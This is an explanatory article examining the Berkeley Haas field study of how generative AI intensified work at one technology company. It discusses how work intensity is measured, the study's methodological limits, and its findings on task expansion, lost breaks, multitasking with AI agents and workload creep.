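# The Berkeley Haas study of generative AI and work intensification

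## What the study claimed and how work is measured

The Berkeley Haas study of work intensification is field research on how generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Gemini that produces text, code or images on request, changed daily work at one American technology company. Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student there, published their first findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026 as "AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It". The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, according to a 9 February blog post about the article by Simon Willison (2026), a software developer. The company is unnamed and employs about 200 people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in the Fortune report *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed to*.

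Ranganathan and Ye claim that employees worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and carried work into more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". They call this combination work intensification. Laura Counts, who interviewed Ye for the university, quotes the claim and describes the research as in progress.

Many people had expected AI to save workers time. Thomson Reuters reported in June 2025 that professionals thought AI would free five hours of their week, or nearly 240 hours a year. Some technology executives went further and spoke of a future in which work is optional (Fortune, 2026). ActivTrak, which sells software that records employees' computer activity, later compared the Thomson Reuters forecast with its own data. Such forecasts assume that people who finish a task faster have time left over. An employee at the company in the Berkeley study had assumed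 the same, but told the researchers, "You just work the same amount or even more" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez).

### Five meanings of "more work"

"More work" can mean longer hours, more effort in each hour, more tasks, a wider range of tasks, or more strain on the worker. These often rise together, but not always, so researchers who measure one may learn little about the others.

Hours, which the British economist Francis Green calls "extensive effort", seem easiest to count, but their average can mislead. Green (1999), in *It's Been a Hard Day's Night*, found that average weekly hours in Britain fell only slightly between 1983 and 1998, from 37.7 to 36.8. Over the same years, the share of people working at least 48 hours a week rose from 17 to 20 percent, and the share working fewer than 20 rose from 10 to over 14 percent. The increase in short weeks offset the increase in long ones in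 the average.

Effort per hour is harder to pin down. Green calls it "intensive effort" or work intensity, and Hunt and Pickard quote his later definition, "the rate of physical and/or mental input to work tasks". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, breaks it down into the pace of tasks, how demanding each one is, whether people do them one at a time or several at once, and how long the gaps between them last. Those gaps matter a good deal to the Berkeley claim. Green uses "porosity" to describe the moments in the working day between tasks when body or mind rests. A worker who fills those moments works more intensely without working longer hours.

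Mental effort has no unit, so Green measures it against a norm, using the unitless ratio *e/ē*, where *e* is the effort a person makes and *ē* is the effort that people regard as normal for the job. Workers can report on this ratio by saying whether they work harder than they used to. In a survey of some 4,000 British workers that Green analysed, 56 percent said their job demanded more effort in 1986 than five years earlier, and 8 percent said less. Average hours stayed nearly flat over most of that period, so data on hours alone would have shown little change.

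The method works only if the norm stays constant. Ye told Counts that expectations can gradually reset, so that extra effort becomes standard performance. If that happens, *ē* rises along with *e*, and a worker who is working harder may report no change. Surveys that ask the same question every year could therefore understate the kind of intensification Ye describes.

The number of tasks completed is also different from effort. In Green's framework, an individual's performance depends on both skill and effort, written *q = g(s, e)*, and an organisation's output depends on everyone's performance and on how well managers arrange the work. Output can therefore rise while effort stays level or falls. A good tool has much the same effect as a gain in skill, so an employee who completes twice as many documents with AI may be doing so because of harder work or better software.

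Task expansion means taking on work that used to belong to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. It changes the kind of work a person does, but not necessarily the amount. A designer who starts writing code has expanded her tasks even if she drops enough design work to keep her total workload the same. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* and linked their answers to official employment records. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers did nothing to promote the tools, compared with roughly 17 percent where employers promoted them. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on recorded hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent.

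Strain is the effect of work on the worker, such as tiredness, stress or more serious harm. It depends on recovery as well as load. Green defines "permanent effort" as the amount a person can keep up without damage to physical or mental health, and notes that the judgment depends on the period considered. Schoolteachers work intensely in term time and recover in long holidays. Foreign exchange dealers may work at an extreme pace for a decade and then burn out. Eight months of observation could reveal early signs of strain but could hardly establish the effects of a pace of work over ten years.

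### A week of forty tasks

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a worker does 40 one-hour tasks a week, with no pauses. Then AI halves the time for 20 of them. The whole list now takes 30 hours (20 tasks at an hour each and 20 at half an hour), which frees 10 hours. The effect on the workload depends on how the worker uses those 10 hours.

| What the worker does with the freed time | Hours at work | Hours spent working | Tasks completed |
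|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Leaves early | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Stays and idles | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Does 20 more half-hour tasks | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Does 30 more half-hour tasks | 45 | 45 | 70 |

In every case, AI has saved 10 hours on the original list of tasks. Only a worker who adds tasks does more work than before, and only the one who adds 30 has a longer week.

On-the-job leisure is paid time at work that is not spent working. Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh (2016), in *Not Working at Work*, estimated it from American time diaries, and Fortune (2016) gave their average as about 34 minutes a day, half of it spent eating. Some of the time saved by AI may also become on-the-job leisure. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and concluded that those who used AI mainly took the benefit in this form. Suh and Oh describe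 this as a fall in work intensity, since people complete the same tasks with less effort and in less time.

In the example, an economist with only payroll records could not tell the worker who idles from the one who does 20 more tasks, because both are recorded as working 40 hours. Yet the first has an easier week than before, and the second produces 50 percent more. The Danish finding of unchanged hours is compatible with either case. In the survey, however, 85 percent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. That is closer to the 60-task week than to the idle one, although it does not show how many extra tasks people finished or how hard they found them.

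Counting tasks per hour does not show whether work has intensified either. The rate rises from 1 to 1.5 for the worker who does 20 more tasks, but it also rises to about 1.33 for the one who goes home after 30 hours, who would hardly be called overworked. Whether effort per hour has gone up depends on how demanding the half-hour tasks are, which the table does not show. If checking a chatbot's draft takes more concentration than writing one, the 60-task week is more intense than the old 40-task week. If it takes less, the extra tasks may add little strain.

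Real work weeks also include pauses, which the example leaves out. At 34 minutes a day, a person who works five days spends nearly three hours a week at work but not working. Someone who filled all of that time with prompts to a chatbot would work about 8 percent more within the same 40 hours, and the increase would not appear in payroll records. Ye describes people sending prompts at lunch and before meetings, which would fill pauses in this way. The prompts they sent in the evening would lengthen the week itself. The size of either change at the Berkeley company is unknown. Neither Counts nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports how many hours employees worked, how many tasks they finished or how long their breaks were.

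### What each kind of evidence can answer

The Berkeley study is an ethnography, in which an observer spends long periods among the people studied and records what they do and say. This method is well suited to studying how workloads grow, including through small decisions that employees would not think to mention in a questionnaire. Interviews at other companies can show whether people there describe the same thing. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for instance, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, its own AI model.

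Researchers can determine whether AI causes a change through controlled experiments, in which they give the tool to some workers at random and withhold it from others. Activity logs, which monitoring software records on workers' computers, show when people work and in which programs, but not how hard they are thinking. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) uses such logs and shows that measures of work can move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, the average workday in the company's data shortened by nine minutes, while the time it classes as productive grew by nineteen.

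Researchers use national surveys and administrative records to measure how common a change is across a whole workforce. Time diaries, in which people account for a full day, also cover time outside work, so they can show what a longer working day displaced. Researchers can ask about strain directly in surveys of fatigue and burnout, but the results depend on what people are able and willing to report. Economic theory addresses why a worker or an employer would use saved time for more tasks rather than rest.

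### Selection

Any comparison between people who use AI and people who do not has a selection problem, because the two groups may already have differed before AI arrived. If ambitious people took up chatbots first and also worked late, a survey would find longer hours among users even if the chatbots had no effect on their hours.

The worry is well founded. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers. ChatGPT users were younger and less experienced than other workers, and had earned slightly more even before ChatGPT existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work. Suh and Oh's Korean survey, which bears more directly on workload, found that more motivated workers were more likely to use generative AI. Every ten extra hours in a person's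 working week was associated with a 2.3-point higher chance of using it, after adjusting for age, education, occupation and other characteristics. Suh and Oh questioned people in mid-2025, when many had already been using the tools, so some of that link could come from AI affecting hours rather than from people with longer hours adopting AI. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Random assignment is the most direct way to deal with selection. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, about half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot assistant by lottery. Because chance decided who got it, the two groups should have had similar habits at the start. But workers with a licence chose how often to use it, and the median one used it in only 39 percent of weeks, so comparing the most frequent users with everybody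 else would bring selection back. Dillon and colleagues therefore reported that workers given a licence spent, on average, 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, whether or not they used it. They then used the lottery to estimate the effect on people who became regular users because of the licence, which was 3.6 fewer hours.

When researchers can't randomly assign who uses AI, they need another way to estimate its effect. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the change in adopters' hours after ChatGPT appeared with the change in similar non-adopters' hours. This removes the effect of constant differences between the groups, such as a habit of working late. The comparison would still mislead if the two groups' hours would have changed differently even without ChatGPT.

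*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) ranks American occupations by their exposure to AI, so a worker's own choice to use chatbots doesn't affect the ranking. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could affect a job's tasks, based on how closely descriptions of those tasks match the text of AI patents. However, this method counts people who have never used a chatbot as exposed, and highly exposed occupations may have changed after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI.

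## How the fieldwork was done and what it can show

Ranganathan and Ye studied one company by watching people work there and talking to them. They did not assign software at random or rank jobs by their exposure to AI. Ranganathan's specialisms include inequality and technological change at work. According to ExpertFile, a directory of experts, she earned her doctorate at MIT's Sloan School of Management and taught at Stanford from 2015 until she joined Berkeley in 2021. Ye, who expects to complete her doctorate in 2028, described the observations and interviews to Counts in the first person, which suggests that she did most of the fieldwork herself.

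### Two days a week on site

The researchers observed work at the company two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, an article on a recruitment site. Over eight months that comes to about 70 days. Ye watched how people structured their days, how they moved between tasks and which tools they used for which work. She also attended meetings and joined in everyday conversations to learn how employees talked about AI and where they disagreed. Moth, a blogger on a site for software developers, writes in *A Study Watched 200 Workers Use AI for Eight Months* that the researchers also tracked internal communications. Ye did not mention this to Counts, and it is unclear which channels the researchers followed or whether they counted messages.

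Ye also conducted more than 40 semi-structured interviews, working from a list of topics and basing follow-up questions on the answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the interviewees worked in engineering, product, design, research and operations. If Ye interviewed nobody twice, she spoke to about a fifth of the staff, or eight people per function on average. How she chose them is unknown, which could matter because enthusiasts may be more willing to discuss AI than colleagues who rarely use it.

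She asked people to take her through their workflows and describe what had changed since AI arrived. Her topics included what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day. Asking about new attempts prompts people to describe work they have added, and Ye lists no matching question about work they had stopped doing. The question about time might have brought this out, but a designer who had replaced some design work with coding could easily sound like one who had only added coding.

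The company offered AI subscriptions to all staff but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*. It is less clear whether managers encouraged people to use them. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that the company "let workers figure it out", which suggests that managers gave little direction.

Press reports describe the tools only as commercially available products. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* guessed that they included something like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because so many of the jobs involved software. It would help to know which tools they were, because chatbots and AI agents would probably change people's habits in different ways. A chatbot answers within seconds, so it fits into a short break. An agent, which carries out a task of several steps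 with little supervision, can run in the background while its user does something else. Ye said that some employees ran several agents at once, but not how many.

### From field notes to a general claim

Ranganathan and Ye wanted to know how AI shaped everyday practice, and began without a hypothesis about whether it reduces or increases work. While observing and talking to people, Ye noticed a pattern in how much effort they put in that did not fit the common expectation that AI saves labour. She told Counts that only then did the two realise there was "something interesting to theorize".

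Ethnographers usually build theory by sorting and comparing their notes. Suppose an observer records that a designer typed a prompt on her way to lunch. The observer labels the note "work started in a pause", a step called coding. Over the next few weeks, she sees an engineer do the same before a meeting and a product manager do it while a file loads, and she gives those notes the same label. She then compares them with notes about people who took their breaks in full. If the people who worked through pauses were using a tool that needs only a sentence to start, she can begin to explain the difference by proposing that easy-to-start tasks can spread into moments too short for other work.

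Next the researcher looks for cases that don't fit, such as a heavy AI user who always leaves his laptop shut at lunch. If she finds any, she may have to drop the explanation or limit it to people whose colleagues expect quick replies. Interviews help her check whether people understand their own behaviour the way she does. The result is a claim about how something happens and under what conditions, rather than an estimate of how often it happens.

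Ye has not publicly described this stage of her analysis in much detail, so readers can't tell how many notes support each part of the claim or what exceptions she found. An observer who notices a pattern halfway through fieldwork may also start to see it everywhere. Ethnographers guard against this by deliberately looking for exceptions and reporting them.

Fieldwork is well suited to studying a process that nobody has thought to measure. Someone designing a survey on AI and workload in early 2025 might well have asked how much time the tools saved, but probably not about prompts typed on the way to lunch. According to Isarta, employees rarely regarded such small actions as extra work, but an observer can still record them.

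Long contact with the same people can also reveal contradictions in what they say. Ye was most surprised that employees described momentum when they talked about prompting and experimenting, but sometimes said they felt busier or more stretched when they reflected on their work as a whole. A questionnaire with a single question about AI might have captured only one of those feelings.

Part of Ye's main finding is that work spread into the evening, when she reports that people sent prompts. She could not watch them do this at home while observing the office during the day, so her evidence must come largely from what employees told her, perhaps supported by the times of their messages. Her evidence for prompts at lunch and before meetings can be more direct.

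### One company, with no "before"

A study of a single company can show that a process exists and how it works, but not how common it is. This company was unusual in giving everyone access to paid tools. Tech Brew cites a Gallup estimate that about 12 percent of American workers use AI daily at work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that people in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers have adopted it.

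Many of the employees also seem to have had some freedom over what they worked on. A product manager with a spare hour can try writing code. Gizmodo says the experience of hospital receptionists and school administrators might be very different. Much of a receptionist's workload depends on how many patients arrive, which a chatbot does not change. The process Ye describes may therefore depend on workers having the freedom to choose their work and a long list of things they would like to do.

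Researchers can test such conditions by comparing workplaces. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a paper from MIT's Industrial Performance Center, covers more than twenty companies in healthcare, life sciences, retail, manufacturing, finance, insurance and real estate. That range allows comparisons that a study of one technology company cannot make. But researchers who divide their time among twenty companies can seldom spend 70 days at each, so they are less likely to notice a habit like prompting over lunch.

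A more serious problem is that "intensifies" describes a change, and no one has published measurements from before it. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by April 2025, so some employees had probably used generative AI before Ye arrived, and she had to rely on their memories of the earlier period. Retrospective questions are common in research on effort, and Green's British survey asked people to look back five years. But someone who feels overstretched today may remember the past as calmer than it was. People may also attribute to AI changes that only happened at the same time, particularly when they are talking to a researcher who is studying AI.

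The published findings also lack counts. ITPro quotes the researchers as writing that AI tools "consistently intensified" work. Yet in Isarta's summary, several participants felt more productive but no less busy, and some felt busier than before. Both could be true if nearly everyone took on more work but only some felt the strain. "Several" out of 40 could mean four people or fifteen, so readers can't tell exactly how widespread the strain was.

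### Other explanations for the same observations

Even if employees were right that they were working harder, something other than AI could have been the cause. For example, if the company won new customers in 2025, everyone would have had more to do with or without AI.

Figures for people who barely used the tools would help to test this. For example, if the working week of heavy AI users rose from 44 to 47 hours, while that of similar colleagues who hardly used AI rose from 44 to 46, things that affected everyone equally, such as new customers, would account for two of the three extra hours, and AI could account for only one. Someone who followed only the heavy users might attribute all three to AI.

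The comparison would be flawed in this company, though, because software engineers had to review code that colleagues in other jobs had produced with AI. An engineer who never used AI could therefore have worked a longer week because colleagues did, and some of the two hours attributed to growth would be an effect of AI. Comparing whole companies that adopted the tools at different times would reduce this problem.

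Unfilled jobs could also have added to people's workloads. Interviewees at the companies Anthropic studied described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Gizmodo quotes the Berkeley researchers as saying that employees "absorbed work that might previously have justified additional help or headcount". Managers may have held off hiring because staff with AI were coping well, in which case AI would be the underlying cause. Or they may have stopped hiring to save money, leaving the remaining staff to use AI to keep up. Comparing the dates of hiring decisions with the dates when each team began to rely on AI would help to distinguish these explanations.

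Managers may put pressure on employees even where AI use is optional. KQED's *AI Is Changing Tech Work* reports that most employees at technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area are expected to use AI regularly. Gizmodo notes that staff at some start-ups also accept very long hours in return for shares, and it is unknown whether the company in the Berkeley study had that kind of culture. Targets, promotion criteria and managers' messages from before and during 2025 would show whether demands rose before workloads did.

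The researchers' own explanation includes some kinds of pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees felt implicit pressure when they saw one another doing more, and Ye describes a cycle in which higher output raises expectations, which raise output further. If managers raised targets because AI had already increased output, that would fit Ye's account, but a new quota imposed for unrelated reasons would be a competing explanation. An interview at the end of the year might not distinguish the two, since the employee would remember pressure in both cases.

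Fear of losing one's job could produce much the same behaviour. Tech Brew reports that over 50,000 American job cuts in 2025 were attributed to AI. Workers who worry about being next may take on extra tasks and use AI visibly to look valuable. If fear was the main cause, workloads should have risen most after news of layoffs, and least among people whose jobs were secure. If people did more because AI made tasks easier to start, each person's workload should have risen after they began using it. It is unknown whether the company cut any jobs during the study.

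Novelty could also explain the extra work. People experiment with new tools, often in their own time, and many lose interest after a few months, so the extra work should fade too. But according to heise's *Study*, a German news report, the excitement wore off and employees then felt overwhelmed by a workload that had quietly grown. This suggests that novelty isn't the whole explanation. However, AI companies released new products throughout 2025, and each may have set off another round of experimenting. Counting each employee's prompts by week since they first used AI would show whether activity settled down.

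Simply comparing AI users with everyone else would run into the selection problem. ActivTrak made such a comparison later in 2026 and found that the users worked longer days, but Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) pointed out that they may have worked long days before they started using AI. Ye had the advantage of following a workplace over time. If she had also had records of the same people from before they used AI, she could have compared each person's work before and after.

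The strongest test at a company of this size would probably be a staggered rollout. Managers would give the tools to teams in random order, a few months apart, and researchers would record hours, tasks and breaks throughout. Growth, fear of layoffs and orders from senior management should affect early and late teams about equally. If each team's work changed relative to that of the teams still waiting when it got the tools, that would suggest that AI was the cause. With about 200 employees, there would be few teams and the estimates would be rough. Researchers would also need to decide what to count, which is easier after months of watching people work.

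### What was still "in progress"

The article came out about two months after the fieldwork ended. Ranganathan and Ye called their research "in-progress", presumably meaning the analysis and writing rather than further observation. Willison called the results "initial findings", and heise called them interim.

Ranganathan and Ye do not appear to have released a working paper, conference paper or journal article from the project by early December 2026, although a preprint could have gone unnoticed. Details that an academic paper would normally contain were still unpublished, including how they chose their interviewees, how they coded their notes, how the five functions differed, which employees did not fit the pattern, and any counts they may have made of messages, tasks or hours. Ethnographic papers often take years to reach a journal, so the delay is not a reason to doubt the finding, but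 other researchers cannot yet check how the two reached it.

Ye observed people using the tools of 2025, and AI agents have since become much more capable. An agent that can finish a long task without help may interrupt its user less often, which would relieve some of the strain she described. But it may also tempt someone who ran three tasks at once in 2025 to run ten and then check ten sets of results.

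## What the researchers saw: more tasks, fewer breaks, more multitasking

Ye told Counts that work intensified in three main ways. People took on tasks from outside their own jobs, worked during moments that used to be pauses, and kept several pieces of work going at once. ITPro calls these task expansion, blurred boundaries between work and home life, and increased multitasking. The researchers' headline claim also includes a faster pace, which has no separate label but seems to come partly from working through pauses and partly from multitasking.

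### Work that used to belong to someone else

"The scope of what counted as 'my job' widened," Ye said. Some of the company's product managers, who decide what software should do and usually leave the programming to engineers, began writing code. Tech Brew reports that designers also took on engineering tasks, and ITPro reports that researchers did too.

Such people had probably stayed out of engineering because they lacked the knowledge and would have needed an engineer's time to acquire it. Employees used AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that they often got guidance from the software rather than from colleagues. A product manager who wants a small tool for sorting customer complaints can describe it in a few sentences, run the code that comes back, and paste any error message into the chat to ask for a correction. Programmers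 call this "vibe coding", a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*.

AI use was optional, and employees' jobs widened because they could do more with it and liked the new tasks. The researchers wrote that AI made doing more feel "possible, accessible, and in many cases intrinsically rewarding", in a passage quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*. Some of the extra work began with people "just trying things". ACS quotes the researchers' conclusion that such efforts "accumulated into a meaningful widening of job scope".

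It is less clear how an experiment became a duty, but one likely cause is maintenance. If colleagues start to rely on the complaint-sorting tool, someone has to repair it when it breaks, and they will probably ask the product manager who made it. She may not have expected a year of upkeep when she chose to spend an afternoon on the tool.

The extra tasks also came from different places, which affects how much work they added. When a designer writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written, the company's total work stays the same. When employees absorb tasks that would have gone to a new hire or, as Landymore reports, to an outside supplier, each employee does more, but the company may get no more done than it would have with the extra help. Other tasks would have stayed undone. Willison quotes the researchers on workers who revived long-deferred jobs because AI could "handle them"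 in the background. Ye has not said how many of the extra tasks came from each source, so it is hard to tell how much the company's total workload grew and how much work was just reassigned.

### What the new coders meant for engineers

Some of the work returned to the engineers as code review, corrections and help for colleagues. Software companies usually have an engineer check new code before it goes into a product, and ITPro reports that checking vibe-coded work added to already heavy workloads. Landymore writes that engineers spent more time correcting AI-generated code, and ACS reports that they also helped colleagues learn to vibe code. Scientific American mentions engineers who helped co-workers with incomplete software.

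An engineer who finds something odd in a colleague's code would normally ask why it was written that way. A product manager who wrote the code with AI may not know, because the method came from the AI. The engineer then has to work out both what the code is meant to do and whether it does it.

Whether engineers gained or lost time overall depends on what would have happened without AI. If a product manager uses AI to build a tool that an engineer would otherwise have spent six hours building, and the engineer spends two hours reviewing it, the engineer saves four hours. But if the tool was so minor that no engineer would have built it, the review adds two hours to her week. Task expansion probably produced both cases, and the second should be more common where people use AI for things that nobody would have attempted before.

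The researchers wrote that people did more "often without being asked to do so". This describes the product manager who decided to write some code, but it applies less well to the engineer who received it, because a colleague had, in effect, asked the engineer to do more.

### Prompts in the gaps of the day

Ye says people lost their pauses because AI makes it so easy to start and continue a task. They prompted at lunch, before meetings, and in the evening "when an idea came to mind". According to Gizmodo, they also did so during meetings and while waiting for things to load. Tech Brew describes a habit of sending one last prompt before lunch or after hours, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that some workers eventually filled most of their time at the office with tasks.

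Someone who is writing a report herself can't make progress on it while she eats lunch. If she gives an AI agent the next step before she leaves her desk, the work continues without her, so leaving without a prompt can seem like a waste of half an hour. But she may then wonder about the result during her meal, and she has to read it when she comes back.

Employees rarely counted these prompts as extra work. Martin (2026), in *When AI makes lawyers work more, not less*, suggests that this is because prompting feels more like chatting than labour. This is his interpretation rather than a finding of the study, as he runs a legal software company and was mainly interested in what the study might mean for lawyers. According to ACS, the researchers found that the small actions still led over time to a day with fewer natural pauses.

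Ten thirty-second prompts take only five minutes, but they could interrupt ten separate pauses. Scientific American and Landymore both report that some employees said their downtime no longer felt as refreshing. This makes sense if rest depends on people not thinking about work, as well as being away from the keyboard.

It is unclear how far work spread beyond office hours. Martin writes that it spread into weekends as well as evenings, but Ye mentioned only evenings to Counts. Typing an occasional idea into a phone after dinner would be a much smaller change than regularly working weekends.

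### Several tasks at once

Employees left AI running in the background, some with several agents at once, while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings. Ye said this created a rhythm in which "both the human and the machine were constantly in motion".

People probably multitask partly because an agent may need several minutes for a task, which is a long time to watch a screen but too short for a proper break. The researchers, quoted in the data and charts blog FlowingData (2026), also point to workers' feeling that they had a "partner" who could help them get through their workload. A person with a helper available may feel that she ought to give it something to do.

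Background work still needs attention. The researchers described continual switching, frequent checking of AI outputs and a growing number of open tasks, which left people with a sense of "always juggling" even when the work felt productive. Interruptions increase with the number of agents. A worker with one agent that takes fifteen minutes per task can concentrate on something else for that time. With three such agents, a result arrives every five minutes on average. She can leave a finished result for a while, but the agent then stands idle.

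Some employees wrote code by hand while AI generated an alternative version. This can help, since the AI's version may be better or may expose a mistake in the employee's. But the employee has to read and compare both versions when the company needs only one, so part of the added effort produces no output that an outsider could count.

Willison recognised the pattern from his own programming. He often runs two or three projects in parallel and gets a great deal done, but after an hour or two he feels that his mental energy for the day is almost gone. He also knows people who lose sleep because they can't resist "just one more prompt". Willison was not in the study, and people who write about AI for a living may use it more heavily than most. His account is still useful because it shows that he completes more work in a day even though he has fewer hours in which he can do it well.

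### How expectations rise

Ye describes a cycle that makes these habits hard to give up. AI lets employees do more, so they produce more. People then expect more of them, which pushes them to expand their work further, presumably with more help from AI.

The *Harvard Business Review* article gives a slightly different version, which Landymore quotes. AI sped up certain tasks, which raised expectations for speed. Working faster made people more reliant on AI, and as they relied on it more, they attempted a wider range of work, which increased the "quantity and density" of their work. The important addition is reliance, because someone whose workload has grown to fit what she can do with AI can't easily stop using it. Without it, she would fall behind on work that everyone now expects.

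Expectations can rise without any instruction from a manager. The researchers wrote that expectations rose through "what became visible and normalized in everyday work", according to FlowingData. Suppose two product managers bring working prototypes to a meeting where people used to bring written proposals. A third who brings only a proposal may look unprepared. Employees can also raise their expectations of themselves, and someone who finished six tasks yesterday may be disappointed with four today.

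The researchers call the result workload creep, a gradual rise in workload that nobody decided on and that becomes normal. An invented example shows how this could happen over three months. Dana is a product manager who works 40 hours a week, half in meetings and half writing proposals and reports.

In the first month, AI cuts Dana's writing time from 20 hours a week to 12. She spends six of the eight saved hours building one prototype a week, which she enjoys, and takes the other two off. An engineer spends an hour reviewing each prototype. In the second month, two other product managers start building prototypes, and soon all three are making two each a week. Dana works on hers over lunch and in the evening. In the third month, her manager plans the next quarter on the assumption that every proposal will come with a prototype, and drops a plan to hire another developer. The engineers now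 spend six hours a week on reviews and ask the product managers to fix faults themselves, which takes Dana three hours.

| Hours per week (invented) | Meetings | Writing | Prototypes | Repairs | Dana's total | Engineers' reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Month 1 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 38 | 1 |
| Month 2 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 44 | 6 |
| Month 3 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 47 | 6 |

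In the third month, AI still saves Dana eight hours of writing a week, but she has added 15 hours of other work. Her week is now seven hours longer than it was before she used AI, although nobody told her to work longer. After one month, she could truthfully have told a researcher that AI had shortened her week. If she now went back to one prototype a week, she would seem to be cutting back, even though she made none before AI.

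The cycle is not inevitable. Dana's workload might have stayed at its first-month level if her colleagues had never seen the prototypes or her manager had kept treating them as optional. Ye's account depends on other people seeing the extra output and adjusting to it, and both are more likely in some jobs than in others.

### Momentum in the moment, strain over the day

Dana could also experience the contrast that surprised Ye most, between feeling momentum while working and feeling strain on reflection. Building any one prototype might be the best part of Dana's week, while the week as a whole leaves her tired. Ye similarly thinks intensification can feel good in short bursts while strain builds up over time. Some employees also told her they felt less able to disconnect fully.

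The researchers' wording varies on how common the second feeling was. Ye told Counts that this different tone "sometimes emerged", but in the passage FlowingData quoted, "many workers" said they felt more pressure than before they used AI.

One employee told the researchers that people work "the same amount or even more." If so, new tasks have taken up at least as much time as AI saved. Dana's new tasks took up more time than AI saved by the second month. The employee did not specify whether "more" meant hours, tasks or effort.

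### What was seen, what was said and what might follow

Some of the study's claims describe things Ye could observe, some rest on what employees told her, and some are predictions. Reports of the study rarely specify whether an example came from observation or an interview, so the following division is approximate.

| Basis | Claims |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that an observer in the office could see | Product managers, designers and researchers did engineering work; engineers reviewed and corrected it; people prompted during lunch and meetings; some ran several agents at once |
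| Experiences that employees had to describe | They felt capable and empowered; they felt more pressure; breaks were less refreshing; they found it harder to disconnect; they sent prompts in the evening |
| Effects that the researchers warn could follow | Fatigue and burnout; poorer judgement; more errors; lower-quality work; higher staff turnover |

The researchers' warnings, unlike their observations, concern what could happen later. Ye said that constant switching and reduced recovery "can impair judgment and increase errors" over time. Scientific American describes fatigue, lower-quality output and turnover as a risk once the early excitement has passed, and Tech Brew places burnout and resignations "in the long run". Ranganathan and Ye have published no figures for burnout, error rates or resignations at the company. Their warnings are reasonable inferences from what they saw, but the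 study does not prove that AI burned out these employees.

Workload creep is harder to classify as a finding or a prediction. ITPro lists it among the risks that workers face, but the researchers' remark, quoted by ACS, about workloads that had quietly grown seems to describe something that had already happened to at least some employees. It is probably best to treat the growth in workload as a finding based largely on interviews, and its harmful consequences as a prediction.

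The cycle is similarly uncertain. The article describes it in the past tense, as something that happened at the company, but Ye told Counts more cautiously that a vicious cycle "can form". An observer might see a product manager produce more in May and hear colleagues expect more in July, but she would have to infer that the first caused the second. The individual steps therefore have more direct support than the claim that each step causes the next.

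Quality also falls partly into both groups. Engineers had to correct colleagues' AI-assisted code, so some of that code was poor when it reached them. But reviews are meant to catch such faults before they reach customers. The warning is about a later stage, when tired people miss more faults, and neither Ye nor the press reports describe this happening.

### If people choose the extra work, is it a problem?

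Counts suggested to Ye that some employers might see voluntary extra work as a win. There is a good case for that view. Employees found it empowering to try work that had been closed to them, and a designer who learns to build what she designs gains a skill that may help her career. According to ITPro, the company also benefited because it needed less outside help and fewer new staff. If employees enjoy a fuller day and their employer gets more from it, outsiders who call the change harmful need to explain why.

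Workers may also like variety. Gizmodo cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 64 percent of American workers were very or extremely satisfied with their relationships with co-workers, but only 37 percent with their skills development. Gizmodo took this as a sign that most people would not enjoy having fewer colleagues and more kinds of work to learn. The low satisfaction with skills development could equally mean that workers want more chances to learn, which AI seems to have given some of the employees in Ye's study. Workers' satisfaction with their co-workers is a better reason for concern, if people ask software for help instead of a colleague. Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker who commented on the study for Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that people who work through breaks give up time with colleagues that matters as much as the work itself.

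Ye accepted that employees who take on more and move faster can look like "the productivity promise being realized", but she worried that the gain may not last. The day becomes denser and more mentally demanding, and people may not notice expectations rising because the expansion feels self-driven and even exciting. The company may then struggle to tell real productivity gains from a pace that its staff can't keep up. Martin adds that managers may overlook the problem because the effort looks voluntary, and so harmless, until errors or resignations appear.

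Much of this answer is a forecast and could be wrong. Some people might settle into a busier routine without losing sleep or making more mistakes, or drop the extra tasks when they stop being fun. If so, employers who saw a win would have been right. Ye's argument is stronger on the question of choice. Dana chose to make her first prototype, but by the third month her manager's plans depended on her making two a week, so the work had become less voluntary. The engineers who reviewed her code had little choice from the start.

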